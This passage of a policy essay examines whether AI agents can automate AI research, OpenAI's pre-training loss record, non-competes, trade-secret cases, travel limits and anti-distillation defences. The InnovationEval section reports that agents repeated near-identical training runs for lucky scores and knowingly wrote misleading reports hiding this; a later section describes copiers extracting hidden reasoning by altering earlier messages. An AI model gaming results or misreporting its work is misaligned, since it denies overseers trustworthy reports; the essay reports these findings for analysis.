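With one of the base models, the score was 32.6 per cent with the full set of procedures and 26.7 per cent with none. Removing only the training procedures gave 20.2 per cent, which is lower than the score with no procedures at all. The procedures may depend on one another, but scores on this benchmark also vary a lot between runs, and a gain of 3.7 points is not far outside that variation.

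*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. Worker agents each explore one line of research, reviewer agents compare the workers' results with the stored evidence, and a main agent decides which lines to continue, check or drop. All of them have to act through a fixed set of commands that give no access to the grading software. The table shows average scores with the larger of the two Qwen3 models. Every system in it ran on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.

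| Qwen3-4B trained by | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 28.1% |
| AutoTrainess | 30.8% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's standard agent software | 43.7% |
| RSI-Master | 54.5% |
| Alibaba's own staff | 66.5% |

These figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because they weight all tests equally and the base model starts much higher. Within the table, RSI-Master closed 69 per cent of the gap to Alibaba's version, and its builders recorded no cheating. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 41.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 37.4 per cent for Alibaba's own version.

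AutoTrainess performed much worse than ordinary agent software in this comparison, the opposite of what its developers found. It may work poorly with Kimi K3, or the people running the comparison may have put less effort into it than into their own system. Either way, a newcomer can't assume that published procedures will work with whatever agent it has.

RSI-Master's result is still the most important one here for followers. The work used no closed models, so no company could have stopped it by cutting off a customer's access. Both groups have also published their code.

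### Choosing experiments

A training lead's judgement is scarcer than the ability to write code, and it is harder to test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement separately from coding. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight research problems cover subjects such as selecting pre-training data and modelling people's preferences. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

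Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 researchers, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work on the same problems with the same coding agent. For each problem they kept the best human attempt and calculated

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' computing time, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as they did. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

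This is evidence against the view that agents can code but have no research judgement. However, there were so few problems that the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The agents also did not have to choose the problems, all of which give quick, clear feedback. Agents have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final scores have improved far more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months.

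*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which each agent had to invent a new post-training method and beat a strong existing one. The existing method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, came from a recent paper and trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $6,000 at $2 an hour and is 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance.

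Epoch AI's answer to its own question is "not yet". Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Sol's method and the human one were compared after similar training time and gains that broke the rules were left out. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

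Both agents wrote misleading reports. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that one would score better by chance, and their own notes show that they knew this. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand.

Comparing the agents with one published method gives a small sample and sets a demanding standard. Researchers publish the ideas that work, so this method was a success selected from many human attempts, most of them unpublished. A typical human team might also have found nothing in the same 3,000 hours.

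The results from newer models matter more for a follower, which mostly wants to copy what others have published. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had evidently seen the paper in training and remembered details of the method. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any agent, but did not match the paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after some poor results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text.

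*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar split between engineering and research. Agents worked on the central questions of two completed but unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that two of the runs spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of a $3,000 budget. One agent stopped seven hours before its deadline, just after its own reviewing program rejected the work again. That program was also more lenient than the human experts, mostly returning "weak reject" on work they rejected outright.

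Agents plan better in a familiar setting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 per cent on Epoch AI's regular work, which includes planning research projects. In an earlier attempt, AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

### Which parts of the job agents can do

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. A shorter list is enough to show where a newcomer could rely on agents.

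| Work | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing and debugging training code | Strong on small models |
| Running a series of experiments | Good, but agents stop early and need checking |
| Training a model for one narrow skill | Sometimes better than the maker's version |
| Choosing experiments for a set problem | Better than experts on eight small problems |
| Reproducing a published method | Partial |
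| Finding a new method | Weak |
| Leading a run on thousands of chips | None |

The last row is empty mainly because such a test would be so expensive. OpenRSI, a research group working with several universities, is planning tests of up to about 21,000 H100-hours per run, at a cost of about $42,000, though its index is still a preview. Even a run of that size would use only about 1.5 per cent of the 1.4 million chip-hours used to train the first version of Olmo 3's largest model, and it would last less than a day on 1,000 chips. The loss spikes and faulty machines that make people who lead training runs valuable often appear only after weeks, so an agent could pass the test and still be unprepared for them.

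How much an agent speeds up a project depends on what it leaves for people to do. If agents handle a share s of the work and do it k times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose coding and debugging take up 70 per cent of a project and agents make them ten times as fast. The project then goes 2.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would raise this only to 3.3, because the remaining 30 per cent takes as long as before. The formula assumes that someone can do the remaining part. An experienced team gets its factor of 2.7, but a newcomer with nobody to judge the results may get a finished project that doesn't work.

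### OpenAI's pre-training record

Public benchmarks don't cover work inside the leading companies, where agents have the most compute and the best data. If agents were greatly speeding up research there, the effect should show up in the companies' models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed that record for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

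The record covers 13 base models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(t)

where p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens in the sample. A lower number means better prediction. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the company used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17.

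The scaling curve that developers use flattens as compute grows, so bigger training runs alone would normally bring smaller and smaller gains.

Agents may have helped, but the dates make them an unlikely cause of the initial break. For a model released in early 2026, OpenAI must have done most of the research during 2025, when even the best public agents scored no more than about 21 per cent on PostTrainBench. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. The post treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Agents could still account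 for some of the later progress.

The acceleration also does not appear in two broad indices of capability, where one would expect it, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note from 5 December. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Public models are still improving, however. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that skills relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

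*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss measures only pre-training, not the gains from reinforcement learning. Loss could therefore miss the kind of post-training work that PostTrainBench shows agents doing.

Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's capability index in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents, but Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in their rate of improvement in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the reason and the company had just introduced reasoning models.

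METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, because Anthropic removed it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it. Anthropic said it removed the details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, knowing how to organise research around agents has become a trade secret, which a newcomer would not get by paying for access to the agents.

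### How agents help followers

AI agents let companies rent engineering skill as they need it. A company in a country where no one has experience training AI models can rent the same agent as a company in San Francisco, or download a slightly weaker one. It can also run fifty copies in a busy week and none the next. According to Anthropic, Alibaba and Zhipu have already used Claude in this way.

Agents could affect the number of capable developers more than the cost of developing a model. In the earlier example with cheap compute, a frontier model cost $650 million, including $300 million for staff. If agents halved the staff bill, the total would fall only to $500 million. But of the 60 organisations that could pay $650 million, only 12 had the know-how. If agents supplied enough of it to one in four of the other 48, the number of capable developers would double to 24. The one in four figure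 is a guess, and on present evidence it is probably too high for pre-training a frontier model, though it is more believable for post-training an open one.

Agents also weaken the advantage of having many engineers. A follower that could attract only five good researchers can now give each of them a team of agents and spend its hiring budget on the few people whose judgement it needs.

### How agents help leaders

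Agents and the experiments they propose both run on chips. When labour was scarce, a company with ten times its rivals' compute could not always use it well. If agents make labour abundant, each company can run as many useful experiments as its chips allow, and the leader can run ten times as many as its rivals. Agents would then partly replace a shortage of people with a shortage of compute. This is bad for companies with less compute today, but it also means that the barrier would fall along with the price of chips.

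The leader can also use models that nobody else has. TasteVal gives a rough way to value this. If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, a leader whose internal agents are m months ahead gets

2^(m/3)

times as much out of each hour of experiments. A head start of six months is worth a factor of four, on top of any difference in chips. The uncertainty in the trend puts the factor anywhere between 2.3 and 11.5. Going by the quality of the final results instead, which doubles every 14.6 months, the same head start is worth only a factor of 1.3. The leader's private advantage might therefore be huge or barely noticeable, depending on whether speed or quality matters more in real research.

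Experienced staff make AI agents more valuable. They notice when an agent has repeated a training run until it got a good result by chance, and they know which of its proposals are worth the compute. Leading developers' agents can also learn from records of frontier runs, including unpublished failures, while outsiders' agents have to rely on published logs from smaller runs.

None of this has yet clearly widened the three-month gap between the best open-weight model and the best public closed ones, although that comparison leaves out models the leaders haven't released.

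### A shorter lag and a bigger lead

Both sides of this argument can be right. In a hypothetical example, a leader stands at level 100 and a follower at 76, where one unit of capability is a month's progress at the pace before agents. Without agents, both advance 12 units a year, so the follower reaches level 100 after 24 months.

Now suppose agents triple the leader's speed, to 36 units a year, and double the follower's, to 24. The follower gains less because it has fewer chips and slightly older agents.

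| Level | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Lag with agents | Lag without agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | now | month 12 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 136 | month 12 | month 30 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 172 | month 24 | month 48 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 208 | month 36 | month 66 | 30 months | 24 months |

The follower now reaches level 100 in half the time. By then the leader is at 136, so its lead has grown from 24 units to 36, and a year later the lead is 48. If a system becomes dangerous at level 100, society has lost a year of preparation, even though the leader is further ahead than before.

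For levels that the leader has yet to reach, the follower's lag starts to grow again. From level 172 upwards, the follower is at least as many months behind the leader as it would be without agents, though it still reaches those levels earlier. With agents, it reaches level 172 in month 48 instead of month 96.

For a level that the leader has already reached, the leader's speed drops out altogether:

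lag = units the follower still has to cover / follower's speed

The 12-month lag depends only on the follower's speed, which in turn depends on which agents it can get. The lag would be the same whether the leader's speed tripled or increased tenfold. It would stay at 24 months if the follower had no agents, and fall to 8 months if the follower had agents as useful as the leader's, though the leader would then stay 24 units ahead.

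In practice, the follower's speed would vary. A faster leader also releases better agents, publishes more results and offers a better model to distil, so the follower gains some of that speed after a delay. The leader could slow this down by keeping its best agents to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling them. The follower could also reach a step that agents can't do, such as keeping a very large training run going for three months, and would then move only as fast as its own staff could manage.

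## Laws and company rules that keep people and secrets in place

Even when AI agents do much of the engineering, a follower gains from hiring people who worked at the leading companies and from learning those companies' unpublished methods. Governments and employers have several ways to prevent both. Most are older than modern AI, and lawmakers designed them for other purposes, such as protecting an employer's investment.

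### Non-compete terms

A non-compete term in an employment contract forbids someone who leaves from joining a competitor for a set time, and the old employer can ask a court to enforce it. California has treated such terms as void since 1872, and since 2024 workers there have been able to sue a company that tries to impose one. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide, but a Texas court struck down the ban in 2024 and the commission stopped defending it a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a researcher can leave one of them and start at another immediately.

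British courts enforce a non-compete if it is a reasonable way to protect a legitimate business interest, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that people working on Gemini often face a six-month restriction and senior researchers a year. Some spend the time on "garden leave", getting full pay but not allowed to work for anyone else.

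Such a wait could slow a follower considerably. Meta hired more than fifty people in the summer of 2025 and released a respectable model the next April. If all of them had been required to wait a year, none would have started work by then. Know-how also loses value during the wait, because training recipes change quickly.

But non-competes delay moves more than they prevent them. Fortune (2026) cites the data company Zeki, which found that 25 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, though some of them probably worked in DeepMind's American offices, under different contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic also haven't needed non-competes to stay ahead of Google.

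Britain may soon restrict non-compete clauses. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) describes a consultation, open until February 2026, whose options included a complete ban and a ban for people who earn less than a threshold, perhaps £125,140 a year. The Competition and Markets Authority favours a ban below a threshold and a legal time limit above it (CMA). Most senior AI researchers earn more than £125,140, so the time limit would apply to them rather than the ban. Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review* notes that an earlier government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never enacted it. That limit would have cut a senior DeepMind researcher's non-compete period by three-quarters.

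### Suits between AI companies

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. In the United States, the owner can sue anyone who steals it or knowingly uses what someone else stole. The law allows competitors to discover the same information independently, as companies behind the leaders have often done with AI training methods.

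The clearest test so far is xAI's litigation over the kind of knowledge this barrier depends on. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had taken secrets about its Grok models. A month later it sued OpenAI, which had recruited Li. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports xAI's theory that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted what Li knew. Much of the amended complaint was about a presentation Li gave during recruitment. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI secrets. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI is suing Li separately.

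Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026, then dismissed it permanently on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that she considered it routine to ask a job candidate about past projects. A rule against such questions would have put almost every employer at risk. American courts are therefore unlikely to stop the job-interview leaks that Chinese recruiters describe, unless the interviewer presses for confidential information.

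Even a company that got past this stage would have trouble winning. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the American law firm Beck Reed Riden asks how xAI could ever have proved that OpenAI used the secrets. A finished model's weights don't show which experiments its developer skipped because a new employee already knew they would fail. Any evidence is in the competitor's internal records.

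Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, might go further because it alleges that people took documents. The suit concerns consumer hardware rather than model training (Taha, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over stealing 'trade secrets'*). Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but using confidential documents they brought with them would be a problem (Reuters, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*).

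### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, and the United States has prosecuted a prominent case involving AI infrastructure. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was negotiating at the time to become technology chief of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, which is part of the infrastructure knowledge that newcomers lack.

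The case took a long time and ended with a short sentence:

- In March 2024 the police arrested Ding, almost two years after the first uploads.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).
- On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).
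- On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, less one day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026)).
- In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them.

Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). His lawyers said the files were personal notes, and according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed them to anyone. The theft was described as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but it went on for eleven months. A careful thief working for an intelligence service would presumably be harder to catch.

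The penalty is unlikely to deter someone who expects to get rich. An offer to a core DeepSeek researcher is worth about $2.8 million a year, fifteen times what Ding has to repay. In 2020 the engineer Anthony Levandowski got a longer sentence, 18 months, for taking secrets of Google's self-driving cars. The judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen (US Department of Justice), but President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any of the sentence. Still, a conviction usually ends a person's career at American AI companies, which may deter people more than a year in prison.

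### Export rules and visas

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the Commerce Department treats the conversation as an export to China (a "deemed export"), and the employer may need a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to published information. The department's control lists have concentrated on chips and the machines that make them, so the rule can keep a chip design from a foreign employee but does much less to restrict advice on training models, such as how to mix data or handle loss spikes.

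The department could add training methods to its lists, but companies would then need licences for many of their own researchers or have to exclude them from the work. Enforcement would also be hard, because officials cannot inspect conversations the way they can inspect chip shipments.

Visa limits keep some people from reaching the knowledge at all. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it links to institutions that support China's military. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment says this is probably because visa rules have tightened and jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to find.

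The size of the change is considerable. If Carnegie's sample of conference authors is representative, about 14,600 of the 25,677 authors in 2025 had first degrees from China. At the 2022 rate, 57 per cent of them would have worked there. The extra 12 points come to

0.12 × 14,600 ≈ 1,750 researchers

Visa rules cannot explain why all of these researchers stayed in China, since the booming industry there would have kept some of them at home anyway. But the timing fits, because someone who could not start an American doctorate in 2020 would be publishing as a young researcher in China by 2025. A restriction meant to protect American technology has therefore probably given Chinese companies more people to recruit.

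Keeping Chinese researchers out also deprives the United States of those who would have stayed. Excluding all 100 Chinese researchers traced by Sheehan and Zhuang would have kept out almost nine who stayed for each one who went to China. The counter-argument is that a few of those who went were very valuable to China, above all Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. ARI proposes vetting Chinese scientists individually instead of holding up whole groups. That would help with known military links, but nobody could have told from a student's application that he would start a leading AI company a decade later.

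### China's travel limits

China is trying to stop its AI experts from leaving. Bloomberg reported in May 2026, citing unnamed sources, that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*). China had long imposed such limits on academics and managers of state companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking senior researchers to hand over their passports. In April the government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country.

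In September, China extended its exit limits to the families of some AI and semiconductor executives. Spouses and children need approval for even a short trip abroad, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Bloomberg's. Officials do not refuse everyone, and it is unclear how many families the rule covers.

A new decree gives some exit bans a firmer legal basis. Since 15 September, ministries have been able to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026)). These bans have no fixed time limit, whereas bans for crimes committed abroad last from six months to three years (DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*). The decree does not account for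 the passports, because most of the researchers affected have broken no rule. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that tracks export rules, had found no reported use of the new power by 6 November.

China's travel restrictions can keep an experienced training lead from taking a job in California more reliably than any court order or salary offer can. They do less to protect methods, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of theirs. They may also drive people away. Bloomberg suggests that young engineers may have to decide early whether to go abroad or to stay and work on something sensitive. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

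### Publishing less and dividing knowledge

Companies can also choose not to publish their methods, without a court or government order. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of its papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive work about generative AI.

An embargo helps little once customers can use the product. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores in less than six months without seeing OpenAI's method. Secrecy probably lasts longer for methods whose effects outsiders cannot see, such as a cheaper way to clean data. Secrecy can also lead more people to leave, and each of them takes some unpublished knowledge along. Zeki's researchers told Fortune that the stricter rules at DeepMind may have weakened one of its main attractions for people who want to publish.

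Another option is to let each employee know only part of the recipe. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had done this with o1, and that staff had to check whether a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it. Suppose that a recipe has m parts, that different people know each one, and that each part has a chance q of reaching a competitor within a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that the competitor gets the whole recipe is

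qᵐ

If q is 50 per cent and the recipe has four parts, the result is about 6 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because a training lead has to understand how the parts fit together and could take most of the recipe to a new job.

*AI Spillover is Different* supports the idea that dividing teams helps protect secrets, since it found that firms learned less from people who came from large hierarchies. But divided teams also work less well. For example, an engineer who isn't allowed to see the data can't tell whether a bad batch of text caused a loss spike. ByteDance's duplicate teams weaken secrecy, because they double the number of people who could reveal its methods.

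### Bombs and codes

The longest delays that secrecy has helped cause were in nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later, Britain after five years, and China and France after about fifteen. Those countries also needed factories for scarce materials, and China and France did not have even an atomic bomb until the 1960s, so secrecy explains only part of the wait. American law on nuclear secrets is also far stricter than any law that applies to AI. It treats the design of a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

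Secrecy had mixed results in cryptography, even though the subject needs little more than mathematicians. Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973. Three academics found the same method in 1977, twenty years before GCHQ admitted that it had been first. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. They may have taken longer to find it because few people outside government were looking for such attacks in the 1970s.

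AI companies are less able to keep secrets than either agency was. They have to sell products, and competitors can see from those products that a method works and train on their outputs. Thousands of well-funded researchers are also looking for the same improvements. And AI companies' employees can leave for a competitor offering ten times their pay, an option the intelligence agencies' mathematicians didn't have.

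### Time gained and its price

The main argument for these measures is that a longer lag gives society more time. Software companies could use six more months to fix security flaws before more people have a model that can exploit them, and researchers could study dangerous behaviour while only a few companies have to respond to it. A company with a secure lead could also delay a release for testing without being overtaken. But nothing obliges it to, and it may use the time to get further ahead.

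The same measures concentrate power in the companies and governments that already have the knowledge. A start-up that wanted to challenge them could not easily hire their staff or learn from their papers. The measures also weaken outside scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, removed from a public assessment most of the evidence that METR had found useful. Safety methods spread through the same papers and job changes as methods for making models more capable, so a company that blocks one kind will often slow the other.

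These restrictions also harm workers. A former DeepMind employee asked who would sign someone who could start only in a year, a wait the employee called "forever in AI", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Employees on garden leave still receive a salary, while a Chinese researcher's child who cannot travel abroad without permission gets nothing in return and never agreed to a contract.

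Giving defenders time to prepare is a good reason to keep a particular dangerous method secret for some months. It is a much weaker reason to restrict where thousands of people can work, because most of what they know is not dangerous and competitors will soon learn much of it.

### Delaying a state or a small group

Closing one route by which knowledge spreads often brings little delay, because others stay open. If a method can reach a competitor by several independent routes, which open at average rates of r₁, r₂ and so on per year, the expected delay in years is

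1 / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Suppose that new hires would reveal a method at a rate of 1 a year, papers and talks at 0.5, and independent discovery at 1. The expected delay is 4.8 months. Stopping the hires raises it to 8 months, and stopping the papers as well raises it to 12. Neither step affects independent discovery, so no combination of secrecy rules could bring the expected delay above a year. (The rates are invented.)

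How much these barriers would slow a determined state depends on whether it already has people who can lead a large training run. China has perhaps 200, so American secrecy can delay its use of a new method by months but cannot stop it from training models. A rich country without such people would have to recruit a team abroad, and limits on travel and employment could delay it for longer. The table gives rough judgements.

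| Measure | A determined state | A small group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete terms | Little delay, since it can employ people where the court has no power | Up to a year, if it needs a particular recruit |
| Trade-secret suits and prosecutions | Little delay, since it can protect the thief | A strong deterrent where police can reach its members |
| Export rules on knowledge | Some delay if it has few experts of its own | Little delay, since published methods are exempt |
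| Visa limits | May help it, as they seem to have helped China | Little delay |
| Exit limits | Possibly years if it has to recruit abroad | Possibly years, if it needs one of the people affected |
| Publishing less | Months, or less if its spies succeed | Possibly years, unless another developer publishes |
| Dividing knowledge | Months | Possibly years, since it could not recruit a whole team |

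The longer delays in the last column apply only to a group that tries to train a strong model from scratch. Few small groups would attempt that when they can download an open-weight model, and nothing in the table stops them from downloading one.

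## Restricting access to models and data

Rules about staff don't stop anyone from getting a capability in easier ways, by copying it from a commercial model or downloading a model that already has it. Companies can make copying harder by limiting who uses a model and how much it reveals. Governments can punish copiers, license exports and restrict the most dangerous data. These measures differ widely in how many months they delay followers, and some delay only certain followers.

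### Checking customers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it also tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which people copying its models had used most often to get access fraudulently. These checks also require honest users to prove who they are, which mostly burdens students, independent researchers and new companies.

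These checks stop a copier that applies under its own name, but resellers evade them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When the company banned an account, another replaced it. A copier can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. Identity checks probably delay a developer that can pay a reseller by days or weeks.

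### Hiding the reasoning

People who copy a model by training another on its outputs most want the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic measured how much this reasoning helps by training one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and the model trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

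Anthropic's best score on that test rose from 72.7 per cent in May 2025 to 80.9 per cent in November 2025. By this measure, hiding the full reasoning sets a copier back by about six months of the leader's progress at the 2025 pace. The real delay is probably shorter, because a copier would also train its model with RL, which could recover some of the difference. Many of the test's tasks are also faulty.

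People trying to copy Claude had got it to reveal reasoning that Anthropic meant to hide, often by altering earlier messages in a conversation. Anthropic's newest models now reject requests with altered messages unless the customer agrees to have the old reasoning removed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August. Some honest developers also alter earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, and they have to change their software or pay for more output.

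Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But Alibaba's exchanges alone may have come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a cut of that size would still leave 15 to 150 billion, or 4 to 38 times as much as DeepSeek used to train its successful small student models. A copier aiming at the frontier presumably needs more data than those models did.

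If a copier needs a fixed amount of data that used to take time t to collect, and the defences make collection k times slower, then

extra delay = t × (k − 1)

If a data set used to take a week to collect, a tenfold cut adds nine weeks and a hundredfold cut adds almost two years. Few copiers would wait two years. They would make do with less data or turn to another company's model.

The defences also block some honest customers. Anthropic's detection system wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, but honest requests greatly outnumber those from copiers. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, 10,000 of them from copiers, and its system catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would block 9,000 requests from copiers and 9,990 from honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, so some customers pay for answers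 they never get. The company also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning copiers away.

The best evidence of an effect on the lag comes from Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, which suggests that the safeguards had delayed it by a month or so. The same person said that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot also expects longer gaps between its models if it loses access to overseas chips, but that delay would come from a shortage of compute.

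On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

### Altered answers

A seller can also give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. If this works, it harms the copier more than a refusal would, because the copier pays for the data, trains on it and may not discover the problem until the trained model performs poorly. But a researcher mistaken for a copier also gets worse answers and can't tell.

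Anthropic tried hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and apologised within days. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers had objected because secretly degraded answers could distort their evaluations of the model. In the apology, quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden safeguards had let Anthropic release the model sooner and with few false alarms, but the company called this "the wrong tradeoff". It now openly sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

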